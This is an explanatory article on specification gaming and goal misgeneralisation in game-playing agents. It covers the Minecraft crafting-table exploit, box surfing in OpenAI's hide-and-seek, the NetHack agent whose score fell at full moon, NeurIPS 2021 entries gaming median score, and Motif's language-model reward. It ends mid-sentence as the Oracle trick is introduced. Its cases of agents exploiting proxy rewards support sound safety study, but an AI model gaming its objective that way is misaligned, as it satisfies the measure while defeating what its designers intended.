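# Specification gaming in games: how hidden rules and special cases make learned strategies fail

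## How game-playing agents are trained, and what they are not told

A game-playing agent is a computer program that learns how to choose its moves through training, whereas older programs followed instructions written by hand. Researchers have built agents for Go, chess and poker, and for video games such as StarCraft II, Minecraft and NetHack, a text-based dungeon game from 1987. Games suit this work because they take little computation to simulate and often run faster than real time, as Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of case histories from machine learning. Agents now beat the best human players in several games.

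Some game-playing agents fail when they meet a rule or condition that never came up in training. One NetHack agent, for example, played much worse whenever the moon was full. Other agents score points in ways nobody intended, like the boat-racing agent that circled a lagoon hitting targets and never finished the race. Researchers call this second kind of failure specification gaming. Explaining either kind requires looking at how an agent learns and what its designers leave out.

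### How an agent learns a game

At each step of play, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen or the stones on a Go board, and returns an action, such as a key press or a move. The game then changes state, and software around the game computes a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In current agents the policy is a neural network, and training means adjusting the numbers inside it. One playthrough is called an episode, and the sum of its rewards is its return, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than early ones.

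In reinforcement learning, the agent starts out acting more or less at random, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to a high return more likely. This works badly when reward is rare. An agent in the game Pokémon Red may take tens of thousands of actions before it earns a badge, and the algorithm then has to determine which of them mattered. In NetHack, the aim is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it back to the surface, and untrained agents achieve this so seldom that they would learn nothing from a reward for it alone. Researchers therefore commonly reward agents for increasing the game's score, which goes up when they kill monsters, collect gold and descend. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable substitute for what the designer wants.

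Imitation learning skips the random phase. The training algorithm takes recorded play and adjusts the policy until it predicts what the human did in each situation. Dharna and colleagues describe how OpenAI's 2022 Minecraft project, Video Pre-Training, did this at scale. Online videos of Minecraft don't show which keys the player pressed, so OpenAI's researchers first recorded a small set of games with the key presses included, and trained a second network to infer the action taken between two successive frames. They used that network to guess the actions in a huge stock of online video, and trained the policy to copy them. They then trained the policy on particular tasks with reinforcement learning. Rudner and Toner (2021) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* that imitation learning is limited by what people can demonstrate, and designers often want a system to do things people cannot.

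Self-play needs no human games. The agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself, and strategies that win become more common. David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo Zero, recalled in an interview that over 40 days of training it discovered corner openings that human players had refined over many centuries, then dropped some of them for openings of its own. But because the agent's only opponents are versions of itself, it gets no practice with any kind of position that none of them ever brings about, however many millions of games it plays.

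### What the interface leaves out

An agent learns a new game from observations, a list of permitted actions and a reward, without the manual, common sense and years of playing other games that a person can draw on.

Pokémon Red has an unstated rule about a small tree that blocks a path the player must take. Walking into the tree does nothing. The player has to teach one of the Pokémon a move called "cut" and use it while standing in front of the tree. Neither the list of buttons nor the reward indicates this, and the player may teach the move long before reaching the tree where it is needed.

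Agents also cannot observe some of the conditions that affect a game. Procgen, a suite of simple video games from OpenAI, generates each level entirely from a number called the seed. The agent sees the level but not the seed. In the standard test, researchers train a policy on 200 seeds and then measure its performance on the full range. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) report in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that policies from ordinary training often fail on levels from seeds not used in training. Procgen is a mild case because a new level at least looks different, whereas the date, which alters the player's luck in NetHack, has far less visible effect on the screen.

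The third omission is something the designers themselves do not know about. In Minecraft, if a player clicks an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid has filled, the item can appear in the inventory without having been crafted. The item is useless and the game records no crafting, but the reward function in the OpenAI project checked the inventory and gave the agent a reward for it. During reinforcement learning, the agent settled on this trick for the crafting table, so it never had a real table on which to make a pickaxe. The researchers suspect that this is the main reason why training from their general Minecraft model did not get as far as a pickaxe. A comparison supports this hypothesis. The trick did not take hold when they started instead from a model of the first few minutes of human play, in which people repeatedly make real tables.

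The tree and the recipe book are hidden rules, meaning rules, mechanics or bugs that affect play but that the interface does not show. The seed and the date are hidden contexts, which are conditions fixed before play starts that the agent cannot control and that change how the game behaves.

### The formal picture

Kirk and colleagues describe all this with a contextual Markov decision process, a family of games indexed by a context $c$. The context can be a seed, an identification number or a list of settings. It stays the same throughout an episode but may change between episodes. It can affect the starting position, how the game responds to actions, what the agent observes and what earns reward. If the observation includes $c$, the context is observed. Otherwise it is hidden, and the agent can at best guess it from what has happened so far.

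Write $V^{R}(\pi;c)$ for the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in context $c$ when $R$ hands out the rewards. Let $R$ be the intended goal, that is, the reward function the designer would write if able to state everything that matters, and let $\tilde{R}$ be the proxy reward actually in use. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi)=\sum_{c} p_{\text{train}}(c)\,V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;c),$$

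where $p_{\text{train}}(c)$ is the training distribution, the share of training episodes that take place in context $c$. What people care about later is

$$J_{\text{use}}(\pi)=\sum_{c} p_{\text{use}}(c)\,V^{R}(\pi;c).$$

Splitting the contexts in this way is standard. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, uses separate training and evaluation distributions and requires the policy to handle the evaluation distribution without further training. The two formulas differ in the distribution and the reward, and each difference produces a different failure.

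Suppose some context $c^*$ has $p_{\text{train}}(c^*)=0$ but does occur in use. Its term in the training sum is zero however well or badly the policy plays $c^*$. Two policies that act alike on every observation the training contexts can produce, and differ only on observations peculiar to $c^*$, therefore get the same training score. The objective doesn't favour the better one, so which one training produces depends on the design of the network, its random starting point and luck.

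If $c^*$ is hidden and looks just like a familiar context, the policy does what it learned to do in the familiar one, which may be wrong under the rules of $c^*$.

A better algorithm cannot solve this problem in general. Kirk and colleagues remark that one can easily construct families of games in which an agent cannot transfer its skill to new contexts without strong prior knowledge. Any success therefore depends on some assumption about how the new contexts resemble the old. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) studies the case where training and test contexts cover different ranges, and has to assume, among other things, that the agent can observe the context. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) add in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that even a game whose screen shows everything becomes, in effect, partly hidden, because a limited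 set of training contexts leaves open which of many possible games the agent is now in.

Training can also fail to correct a policy's behaviour in a context that is rare rather than absent. Suppose returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a context turns up in one training game out of a thousand. A policy that loses everything there lowers its average return by at most 0.001, which is easily lost in the noise of training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) formalised this observation as a theorem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They use the example of a mouse in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" call for the same moves in almost every maze. Let $\alpha$ be the share of training mazes in which the two rules call for different moves, and $\beta$ the share of such mazes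 in use. In each of these mazes, a corner-seeking policy falls short of the best possible return by at least $C$. Real training never reaches the exact optimum, so suppose it stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can stop at a policy that always heads for the corner, and that policy can lose more than $\beta C$ in use. With $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.45 in use.

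The theorem shows that such a policy can survive training, but not that training will find it. The result is more worrying because the reward in this setting is correct throughout, so a designer can specify exactly the intended goal and still get a policy that behaves as if it had a different one.

**A proxy that differs from the goal.** Now let $p_{\text{train}}$ and $p_{\text{use}}$ be the same, so the agent meets nothing new after training, but let the proxy reward differ from the intended one. Suppose one policy plays as intended and earns 100 under the proxy, while another exploits a loophole, earns 120 and achieves nothing the designer wanted. Training that works properly will select the second policy, because its proxy reward is higher.

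In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if an increase in expected proxy return can never come with a decrease in expected true return. In the notation above, no policy can do better than another under $\tilde{R}$ but worse under $R$. If such a pair of policies exists, a stronger search is more likely to find it. More training on the same contexts does not help when a context is missing, and it can do harm when the proxy is faulty.

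The usual yardstick for generalisation catches only one of these problems. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the return in the training contexts minus the return in the test contexts. A policy that stumbles over new contexts has a large gap. A policy that exploits the proxy equally well everywhere has a gap of zero, because both halves of the subtraction use the proxy. (So does a policy that plays at random, as they point out.)

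### What counts as specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as literally specified but does not achieve the outcome its designer intended. This definition, the one in general use, comes from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at the AI company DeepMind. When the objective is a reward, the behaviour is also called reward hacking. In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and the reward depended on the height of the red block's underside. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it, which is hard, the agent flipped it over so that its underside was on top.

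They define "specification" broadly to include the reward, any extra rewards along the way and the choice of training environment, so a bug in a simulator counts as a fault in the specification. They argue that the bug matters less than the false assumption behind it, and that such assumptions are mostly details the designer never thought of. Dharna and colleagues likewise sort their cases by whether the agent exploited the reward or the environment, and admit that the boundary is fuzzy. In OpenAI's simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders at first played on an endless plain, and they learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers fixed this by enclosing the space and adding a penalty for leaving it, so the case fits either category. Later the seekers learned to "surf" on top of boxes, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the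 ground.

Strictly, then, only the faulty proxy leads to specification gaming. A policy that performs badly in an unfamiliar context satisfies neither the literal objective nor the intended one. Even the mouse that runs to an empty corner is not gaming its specification, since the corner gives no reward. This is called goal misgeneralisation, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues distinguish from incompetence because the mouse still navigates the maze well. Rudner and Toner's series of briefs on AI safety also treats robustness, which covers behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, separately from specification.

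These two problems are still worth studying together. In both, the designer left something out, either a condition from the training games or a clause from the objective, and the training score doesn't reveal the omission. Conditions that never appear in training can't affect the score, and exploits raise it. Fixing either problem starts with somebody noticing what is missing. The two can also combine, as when a proxy matches the goal in every training context and differs from it only in a new one.

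### Where the cases come from

Much of the evidence is anecdotal. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming from older lists and other researchers' contributions. The fullest recent source is a collection of 26 cases, published in August 2026, that represents the work of more than 100 researchers. Dharna and colleagues, who compiled it, count 16 of the cases as new, though several of these add detail to work that was already public. Most of the 16 are told by the people who ran the experiments, and the other ten cases come from interviews, blog posts and papers. Only eight of the 26 are about agents that exploited a loophole in a game. The others concern brilliant play, robots, language models or scientific discovery.

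First-hand accounts improve on the earlier stories, which, according to the call for contributions, usually travel by word of mouth, "meaning we do not know to what extent they are true". A researcher who watched the training runs can report what the reward was and how the team found the trick, but can't always explain why it happened. In one case, a program meant to set fair physical challenges for two agents appeared to help one and hinder the other, and the researchers never fully worked out how it told them apart.

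The larger problem is selection. The call asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially where the behaviour might seem unsafe, and the organisers also wrote directly to people they thought had a good one. A failure entered the collection only if somebody noticed it and found it worth telling. Nobody counted the training runs without such failures, so the collection gives no rate. Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. They may well be right, and it is some evidence for their view that unrelated methods have repeatedly produced similar tricks. A simulated humanoid slid along on its hips, and years earlier a six-legged robot under a different algorithm had flipped onto its back to move without using its feet. But the call would have gathered stories like these even if such behaviour were rare.

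The collections also probably contain too many faulty proxies and too few missing contexts, because people are more likely to report failures that make good stories. An agent that surfs on boxes is a good story, but few people would write in about one that plays badly on an unfamiliar level. Controlled tests such as Procgen's are therefore better evidence about missing contexts. A well-documented anecdote, if true, can show that a failure is possible and how it happened.

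### The superweapons that no AI designed

One well-known story is not. In 2016 Frontier, the developer of the space game Elite Dangerous, released an update that improved the computer-controlled pilots and let players modify their weapons. Players then began meeting enemy ships with impossible guns. Kotaku UK's *Elite's AI Created Super Weapons and Started Hunting Players. Skynet is Here* (2016) reported that the AI was "crafting super weapons that the designers had never intended". PC Gamer's *Elite Dangerous patch stops AI developing WMDs* also reported that the AI was building entirely new weapons. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm and near-harm from AI, lists the incident as "Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game".

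Mark Allen, a programmer on the game, explained the actual cause on Frontier's forum, in the thread *2.1 Discussion on AI weapon spam "rate of fire" bug*. A player called Darwin (2016) had relayed his explanation in *Adjustment to NPC weapon configuration* by 1 June. Each weapon in the game has a record of some 40 to 50 values, such as its range and rate of fire, and a pointer that stores the record's location in memory. Allen had changed how the pointers worked to make weapons modifiable. Elite Dangerous divides the simulation of computer-controlled ships among the players' machines, and when a ship passed from one machine to another, a mistake in the new code could leave a weapon's pointer directed at a different weapon's record. The error checks did not detect this because that record was also valid. A railgun could therefore take its firing instructions from a kind of shotgun, which called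 for 12 shots at once, and another part of the program would fire 12 railgun shots. Human players never had such weapons because their ships are never transferred between machines.

Allen describes no training, reward or policy that improved with practice. The bug could combine almost any two weapons and did not favour the deadlier pairs, but those were the ones players noticed. Frontier's early statement said that a networking issue was behind the bug and had "allowed the NPC AI to merge weapon stats". Both magazines quoted the networking explanation, but the headlines emphasised the part about the AI.

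The Minecraft case also involved a bug, but it was a genuine case of specification gaming because the false crafting table raised the reward, which led the agent to produce it more and more often. If the reward function had ignored the useless item, reinforcement learning would not have reinforced the trick. Elite Dangerous had no reward to change, so getting rid of the superweapons meant correcting the pointer.

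## The NetHack agent that lost 40% of its score at full moon

In May 2024 Bartłomiej Cupiał and Maciej Wołczyk, machine-learning researchers at the Polish institute IDEAS NCBR, saw a NetHack agent's average score fall from about 5,000 points to about 3,000. The cause was a full moon, not a bug in their code. NetHack works out the phase of the moon from the computer's clock and changes its rules slightly when the moon is full. Unlike the enemy ships in Elite Dangerous, this agent had a learned policy, which stopped working well when this hidden condition changed.

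### NetHack as a test for agents

In NetHack, the player's hero must retrieve an amulet from more than 50 levels down, bring it back out, and then get through five final levels to offer it to a god. The game generates its levels at random, so a player almost never faces the same situation twice. It also has many rules that interact. A can of grease, for example, protects the hero's armour from rust and stops a kraken from gripping it, but a cursed can greases the hero's hands instead, making the hero drop their weapon. Human players often rely on guides and a wiki to learn such rules.

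*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues, 2020) introduced NLE, the software that connects agents to the game. At each step the agent receives the map symbols, the hero's statistics (health, hunger and so on), the inventory, and the message at the top of the screen reporting what just happened. It then chooses one of 93 actions, the same ones a human player has. NLE keeps the game's original rules, including all their oddities.

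Küttler and colleagues added more control over the game's random numbers. In NetHack, the seed fixes the dice rolls as well as the dungeon layout. They changed the seed after every training game, and they ask other researchers to report an average score over 1,000 games on seeds the agent has never played. They also ask for a full description of the hero, the game options, the permitted actions and the number of training seeds. They don't ask for the date, so two laboratories can follow the protocol exactly and still test their agents under different rules.

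A score of 5,000 is low by human standards. People who win NetHack finish with anywhere from a few hundred thousand points to tens of millions. The winner of a 2021 competition for NetHack programs had a median score of 5,300, which *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) describes as only just above a beginner's. Points are also an imperfect measure. Dharna and colleagues report that many agents in that competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Even so, the best neural network before 2024 scored only about 5,000.

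### What the date changes

The game checks the date only when a player starts a game or restores a saved one, according to the NetHack Wiki's *Time*. If a game begins at full moon and the player never saves it, the full-moon rules apply until the game ends, even if the real moon has waned. The game divides the lunar month into eight phases of three or four days each, so its full moon lasts longer than the real one. The game also has special rules for Friday the 13th.

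| Date | Opening message | Base Luck | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | none about the date | 0 | none |
| Full moon | "You are lucky! Full moon tonight." | +1 | Werecreatures are usually in animal form; dogs sometimes resist taming at night |
| New moon | "Be careful! New moon tonight." | 0 | A cockatrice's hissing attack always starts turning the hero to stone, unless the hero carries a lizard corpse |
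| Friday the 13th | "Watch out! Bad things can happen on Friday the 13th." | −1 | Prayers fail while Luck is negative |
| Full moon on Friday the 13th | both of the above | 0 | As at full moon |

Luck is a hidden number that affects many of the game's chance events. In a fight, the player hits if the roll of a 20-sided die is below a certain number, and Luck adds to that number. The extra point of Luck at full moon therefore helps the player slightly, making a hit at most 5 percentage points more likely.

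Friday the 13th lowers Luck by only one point, but that is normally enough to make prayer fail. On other days, a hero in serious trouble who has not prayed recently can normally recover by praying. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) records a game, scoring 25,822, in which an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 prayed with 8 of its 94 hit points left, recovered fully and played on. *The effects of real-world time, date and moon phase in NetHack* (Waijers and O'Donnell, 2003) points out that the gods reject prayers while Luck is negative, so the same prayer would have failed on Friday the 13th unless the hero had gained extra Luck. *The Worst Possible Day to Play Nethack*, on the games blog Set Side B, names a Friday the 13th at new moon as the worst day, because the cockatrice is at its most dangerous and prayer, which would normally stop the hero turning to stone, doesn't work.

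None of these rules depends on the seed, so a researcher who runs the same agent on the same seed a week later may get a different game.

### The search for the bug

The agent had learned by imitation. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) started from a policy that Jens Tuyls and colleagues had trained to copy AutoAscend, a rule-based program that was then the best NetHack bot. They had trained it on 115 billion steps of AutoAscend's play. The policy scored a little over 5,000 with a human monk, the only character Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues tested. The agent in the moon case had the same score, and Tuyls's suggestion solved the problem, so the agent was very probably this policy or a closely related one.

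Cupiał told the story in a thread on X on 24 May 2024. When the score dropped to about 3,000, the two researchers tried other random seeds, other versions of their code, another version of CUDA (the Nvidia software that lets programs use a graphics processor) and another machine, but none of these changes helped.

These tests were sensible, since a changed software library can alter a network's calculations and an unlucky set of seeds can lower an average. But they all took place at full moon, and neither running last month's code nor switching computers changed the date the game used.

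Tuyls then suggested that the moon might be responsible. Cupiał and Wołczyk changed the clock, and the score went back to about 5,000. The dates also fit, since NetHack's moon-phase formula gives a full moon on 22, 23 and 24 May 2024.

The clock test changed only the date, which had no other obvious connection to the agent, and the score recovered. That establishes the date as the cause about as firmly as a single test can. The test can't show which of the date's effects lowered the score, because moving the clock switches all of them at once. Cupiał gave the scores as round numbers, so the 40% is approximate.

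Wołczyk and colleagues were studying how policies lose skills, so the moon could easily have misled them if nobody had thought of it. When they trained the copy of AutoAscend further with ordinary reinforcement learning, its score fell and did not recover, because training on the first level of the dungeon made it worse at later ones. Adding a penalty for departing from the original policy's choices prevented this, and the score rose to more than 10,000. If someone had tested a policy before and after further training, with a full moon only on the second date, the drop would have looked very much like forgetting.

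### Why an easier game led to a worse score

If the agent had chosen its actions at full moon exactly as it did on other days, its blows would have landed slightly more often, and it should have scored slightly more. The werecreatures would have reduced its score, but they are one kind of monster among hundreds, and it is hard to see how they could have lowered the average score by 40%. So the agent itself must have been playing worse, probably because it made choices at full moon that it would not have made on an ordinary day.

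The usual explanation is that the agent had never trained at full moon. In the notation of the formal picture, the full moon is a context $c^*$ with $p_{\text{train}}(c^*)=0$. Even 115 billion steps of training data could have missed the full moon, because many computers working in parallel can record a lot of play between one full moon and the next. Checking the dates on the recordings, or searching them for the full-moon message, would show whether they include one.

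Even if the explanation is right, it doesn't identify what about the full moon was so unfamiliar. It may have been the message "You are lucky! Full moon tonight.", which a person can read and then carry on playing. A neural network processes the letters as numbers, along with everything else on the screen, and if that combination never came up in training, its effect on the choice of action is more or less arbitrary. This can only happen if the network receives the message line. The message could not have affected the agents that Küttler and colleagues trained for their own paper, which received the map and the hero's statistics but no messages.

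The message appears only at the start of a game, so it would also need some way to affect the thousands of moves that follow. Many NetHack agents have a memory that could provide this. Küttler and colleagues, for example, used an LSTM, a network that passes an internal memory from each step to the next. A disturbance on the first move can stay in that memory for some time.

The other possible cause is the change in the rules. With more Luck, the same actions lead to somewhat different results, and the agent may end up in situations that AutoAscend rarely met. A shift of one point seems less likely to matter much, because nearly everything that happens to a hero with Luck of +1 also happens, a little less often, to a hero with Luck of 0. The message is therefore the more likely cause, but this argument rests on plausibility, and the two scores alone can't confirm it.

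Whichever it was, the initial disturbance could have been small, because errors compound in a long game. One odd move can put an imitating policy in a situation the expert never faced, where its next move is less reliable. The copy of AutoAscend had this problem even on ordinary days. Wołczyk and colleagues found that it rarely left the first level, while AutoAscend regularly went deeper. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (Tuyls et al., 2023) reports a related pattern across many agents. Those that predicted the expert's actions more accurately had higher average scores, and the relation was smooth.

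A rough calculation shows how little it takes. Suppose that on an ordinary day the agent makes a fatal mistake once in 2,000 turns on average, so that an average game lasts 2,000 turns, and suppose that points come in at a steady rate. To lose 40% of its score, the agent has to die after 1,200 turns instead. The extra risk per turn is

$$\frac{1}{1200}-\frac{1}{2000}=\frac{1}{3000}.$$

If the agent normally survives for an average of 2,000 turns, one additional fatal mistake every 3,000 turns is enough to shorten its average game by 40%. The 2,000 is made up, but the proportions are the same for any length of game. Someone watching the agent for a few hundred turns at full moon might well see nothing wrong with its play.

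### How to tell the causes apart

Cupiał and Wołczyk's test compared the agent's average score on an ordinary day, about 5000, with its average at full moon, about 3000. At full moon the game both shows a message and raises the hero's base Luck from 0 to 1, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects. That would require also testing the message without the Luck bonus and the bonus without the message. NetHack's source code is open, so a researcher could produce either condition with a small edit.

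If $S(1,0)$ came out near 3,000 and $S(0,1)$ at 5,000 or slightly above, the message would be the cause. The opposite result would point to Luck. If both scores stayed near 5,000, that would mean the agent can cope with either change alone but not with both together. The werecreatures should stay in their ordinary state in all four conditions so that they don't confound the comparison.

An easier version of this test changes the date instead of editing the game. At new moon the game shows an unfamiliar message, leaves Luck at 0 and changes only one rule, the effect of a cockatrice's hiss, which an agent that seldom leaves the first level will rarely encounter. If the agent also scored much lower at new moon, an unfamiliar message would be enough to explain the failure. If it played normally, the result would be harder to interpret, since the training recordings might have included a new moon.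 Another useful date is 13 June 2025, which was a Friday the 13th and, by NetHack's calculation, a full moon. The two adjustments to Luck cancel out, but the full-moon message still appears. This test is slightly less clean than editing the game because the Friday the 13th warning appears too.

AutoAscend should play under the same conditions as a control, because its hand-written rules don't depend on training data. If it scored as well as usual at full moon while its learned copy lost 40%, that would show that the game had not become harder for a competent player and that the drop came from what the copy had learned.

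Either the message or the bonus could cause small errors that compound over a game, so compounding needs a different measurement. A researcher could take positions from the early, middle and late parts of recorded games, show each to the agent with and without the full-moon message, and count how often its choice changed. If its choice rarely changed at any stage but the final score still fell sharply, that would show that small errors had built up. If the agent chose badly from the first move on, the message would be directly causing most of the drop in score.

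### How an average can hide the failure

NetHack's full moon takes up about one day in eight. If someone tested this agent on dates spread evenly over the month, the expected score would be

$$\tfrac{7}{8}\times 5000+\tfrac{1}{8}\times 3000=4750.$$

A failure that costs 40% of the score when it happens shows up in the average as a loss of 5%, or 250 points.

That is hard to detect because NetHack scores vary so much from game to game. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which tests language models on the game, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 1,279 points over 32 games when choosing among ready-made skills rather than single key presses. The standard error was about 152, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 860 points between games, or two-thirds of the average. If the copy of AutoAscend varied as much relative to its average, the standard error over 64 games would be about 420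 points, so a drop of 2,000 points would stand out but a loss of 250 would not. Over the 1,000 games that Küttler and colleagues ask for, the standard error would still be about 106, which makes a loss of 250 visible but not unmistakable.

NLE runs so fast that a batch of 1,000 test games may well start and finish on the same day, so in practice researchers don't spread them over a month. Such a test would give this agent a score of about 5,000, or about 3,000 at full moon, and almost never 4,750. Running the games on one date made the failure large enough for Cupiał and Wołczyk to notice.

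The full-moon effect also makes comparisons between agents unreliable. Suppose two laboratories have equally good agents with the same weakness, and each tests its agent on a day chosen without regard to the moon. The chance that exactly one of them picks a full moon is $2\times\tfrac18\times\tfrac78$, or about 22%. In those cases one agent will score 40% lower than the other, even though both laboratories followed the protocol.

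Setting the clock to a fixed date before every test would make the scores reproducible, but the agent would still play badly at full moon, and the tests would no longer reveal it. To remove the weakness, the designers would have to vary the date during training, and they would first have to know that the date matters.

### NetHack 5.0

NetHack 5.0, which the game's developers released in May 2026, has since opened a wider gap of the same kind. According to Slashdot's *NetHack 5.0 Released*, the new version generates its dungeons with scripts in the programming language Lua and offers beginners a tutorial. Players who commented on the news had already found non-rectangular rooms, rooms full of ice, rooms inside other rooms, and gardens of statues, some of which turn out to be monsters. Others mentioned new terrain in Gehennom, the game's version of hell.

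Agents still train on the old version of NetHack. PyPI's download page, *NetHack Learning Environment (NLE)*, shows that NLE 1.3.0, from April 2026, runs NetHack 3.6.7. The original NLE of 2020 ran 3.6.6, and GitHub's *Releases* lists the move to 3.6.7, a small patch, under NLE 1.0.0. Moving to NetHack 5.0 would take much more work, because NLE is a modified copy of NetHack's code and its maintainers would have to fit their changes into a program that others have altered extensively.

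Version 5.0 changes the dungeon itself, whereas a full moon changes only one number and a few details. An agent that spends nearly all its time on the first level could still encounter an unfamiliar room there, and its network may have no way to represent some of what it sees. Küttler and colleagues' agents learned a separate set of numbers for each of the 5,991 symbols that could appear on the map, so they would have learned nothing for any symbol added since. The effect of the new version is also harder to measure, because researchers can produce a full moon by changing the clock, but no setting in NLE 1.3.0 produces NetHack 5.0.

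Even the moon rules differ between versions of NetHack. In older versions, carrying a lizard corpse protects the hero against the new moon's effect on a cockatrice's hiss. According to the NetHack Wiki, the developers removed this protection in 3.7.0, the development version later released as 5.0. An agent that had learned to carry a lizard corpse at new moon would keep doing so in the new version, where the corpse no longer gives this protection.

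## The NetHack agent that hallucinated its goal

The full moon made a NetHack agent score less than it could have. But other agents have done well on the measure their designers chose without getting any closer to winning the game.

Researchers reward NetHack agents for score because wins are too rare to learn from. Küttler and colleagues also recommended using score to compare agents, but they thought that training an agent to maximise it would probably not be enough to solve the game. Expert players can win while deliberately keeping their score low.

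### Staying upstairs for points

The 2021 NetHack Challenge, held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, showed that score can be a poor measure of progress in the game. The organisers ranked entries by number of games won, then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so median score decided the ranking. According to *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, a winning game needs at least 12,200 points. The top program scored more than 30,000 in one out of 20 games with a Valkyrie, one of the stronger characters, but was still far from winning.

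Each agent had to play every type of character, including weak ones such as the Tourist and the Healer. Because a median depends only on the middle of the list, teams had good reason to protect weak characters and little reason to push strong ones further. If five games score 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 points, raising the best one to 50,000 leaves the median at 3,000, but raising the two worst to 3,500 lifts the median to 3,500.

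Some entries kept the hero on the top levels, away from dangerous monsters. This probably explains why so many heroes starved, since a hero who doesn't explore runs out of food. Other entries quit a game once their score was high enough, which saved time for the remaining games. The best neural entry quit 46% of its games.

Dharna and colleagues say the agents "learned" to stay on the upper levels. The competition's organisers, however, describe this restriction as intentional and write that many teams pursued score at the expense of descending. At least some of this behaviour was therefore people gaming a metric with hand-written rules, which makes the competition weaker evidence about what learned policies do.

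Most of the successful entries had no learned policy. Hand-written programs, which researchers call symbolic, took the top three places overall. The best of them had nearly three times the median score of the best neural entry, and its highest score in a single game was about five times the neural entry's. Even the neural entry, from team RAPH, used a network only for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else.

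Hand-written rules did so well because programmers could put what they knew about NetHack, such as how to avoid starving, directly into the agent. AutoAscend, the winner, ate fresh and safe corpses until it was full, ate rations when it was hungry, and prayed when it was fainting if at least 500 turns had passed since its last prayer. A learning agent has to discover that prayer cures hunger, which is hard because the points it gains from living longer arrive many turns after the prayer.

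ICLR Blogposts' *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* makes a more basic objection to maximising score. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so the supply of points never ends, and an agent that maximised score perfectly would never finish the game. The post proposes rewarding the agent for each new map square it sees. A dungeon has a limited number of squares, so an agent that had explored them all could gain more reward only from a bonus for winning. This objection concerns a perfect agent, but the 2021 entries had a simpler reason to stay on the upper levels, since the lower ones would have killed them.

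### A reward made from a language model's preferences

In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) looked for a better source of reward in a language model, which has been trained on a lot of writing about games like NetHack. Their method, also called Motif, uses the short messages at the top of the screen, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!", which appear on 10 to 20% of screens.

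The researchers recorded games played by an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent at different stages of its training and drew 500,000 pairs of screens from the recordings. For each pair, they prompted Llama 2, a language model from Meta, to summarise NetHack, analyse the messages shown on the two screens, and choose the better message or neither. The prompts did not include the map, and Llama 2 did not choose any of the agent's moves.

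They then trained a small network to assign each message $m$ a number $r(m)$ that fitted these choices. The network models the probability of preferring message $a$ to message $b$ as

$$P(a\succ b)=\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)}+e^{r(b)}}.$$

If $r(a)$ is 2 higher than $r(b)$, for example, the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers $a$ is about 88%. Training adjusts $r$ so that these probabilities match the recorded preferences as closely as possible.

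The numbers became the agent's reward after two changes. Messages in the lower half of the range earned nothing, which removed some of the noise from Llama 2's mistakes. The $n$-th appearance of a message in a game earned $r(m)/n^3$, so the second appearance earned an eighth as much as the first. Without this discount, agents got stuck in endless loops, going after armour and weapons that their set of actions didn't let them use.

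Most of the resulting preferences were sensible. Opening doors and going down stairs ranked high, and kicking the kitten ranked low. But when the researchers changed the prompt to favour agents that descend, one of the messages that rose most in the ranking was "You are lucky! Full moon tonight.", which no action can trigger.

Agents trained only on this reward scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. The score-trained agent rushed down the dungeon, collecting points for depth and gold, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The Motif agent fought more, gained more experience and lived longer. The score-trained agent also killed its own pet in 99.4% of games, because doing so earns points and leaves more monsters for the hero to kill. The Motif agent killed its pet in 33.4% of games, though this rate varied a lot between training runs.

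The same measure led this agent to descend too fast and rewarded the 2021 entries for staying on the upper levels. Both depth and kills raise the score, and which adds more points depends on how well the agent fights, how long it survives and how the researchers evaluate it.

### How the agent "found" the Oracle

The Oracle is a character who lives somewhere between the fifth and ninth levels of the dungeon. In NLE's Oracle task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the Oracle and nothing for getting closer. Küttler and colleagues' agents succeeded only once, in a lucky game with a Valkyrie. In Klissarov and colleagues' tests, an agent trained on the task reward alone never found the Oracle, nor did one trained on the language-model reward alone. Three established methods that add a bonus for unfamiliar situations made no meaningful progress either.

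When Klissarov and colleagues added the language-model reward to the task reward, the agent succeeded in about 30% of games, averaged over ten training runs. Dharna and colleagues report 40%, but the original paper and D'Oro's later account both give 30%.

The researchers then looked at what the successful agents were doing, and found that they almost never left the first level. The trick went like this:

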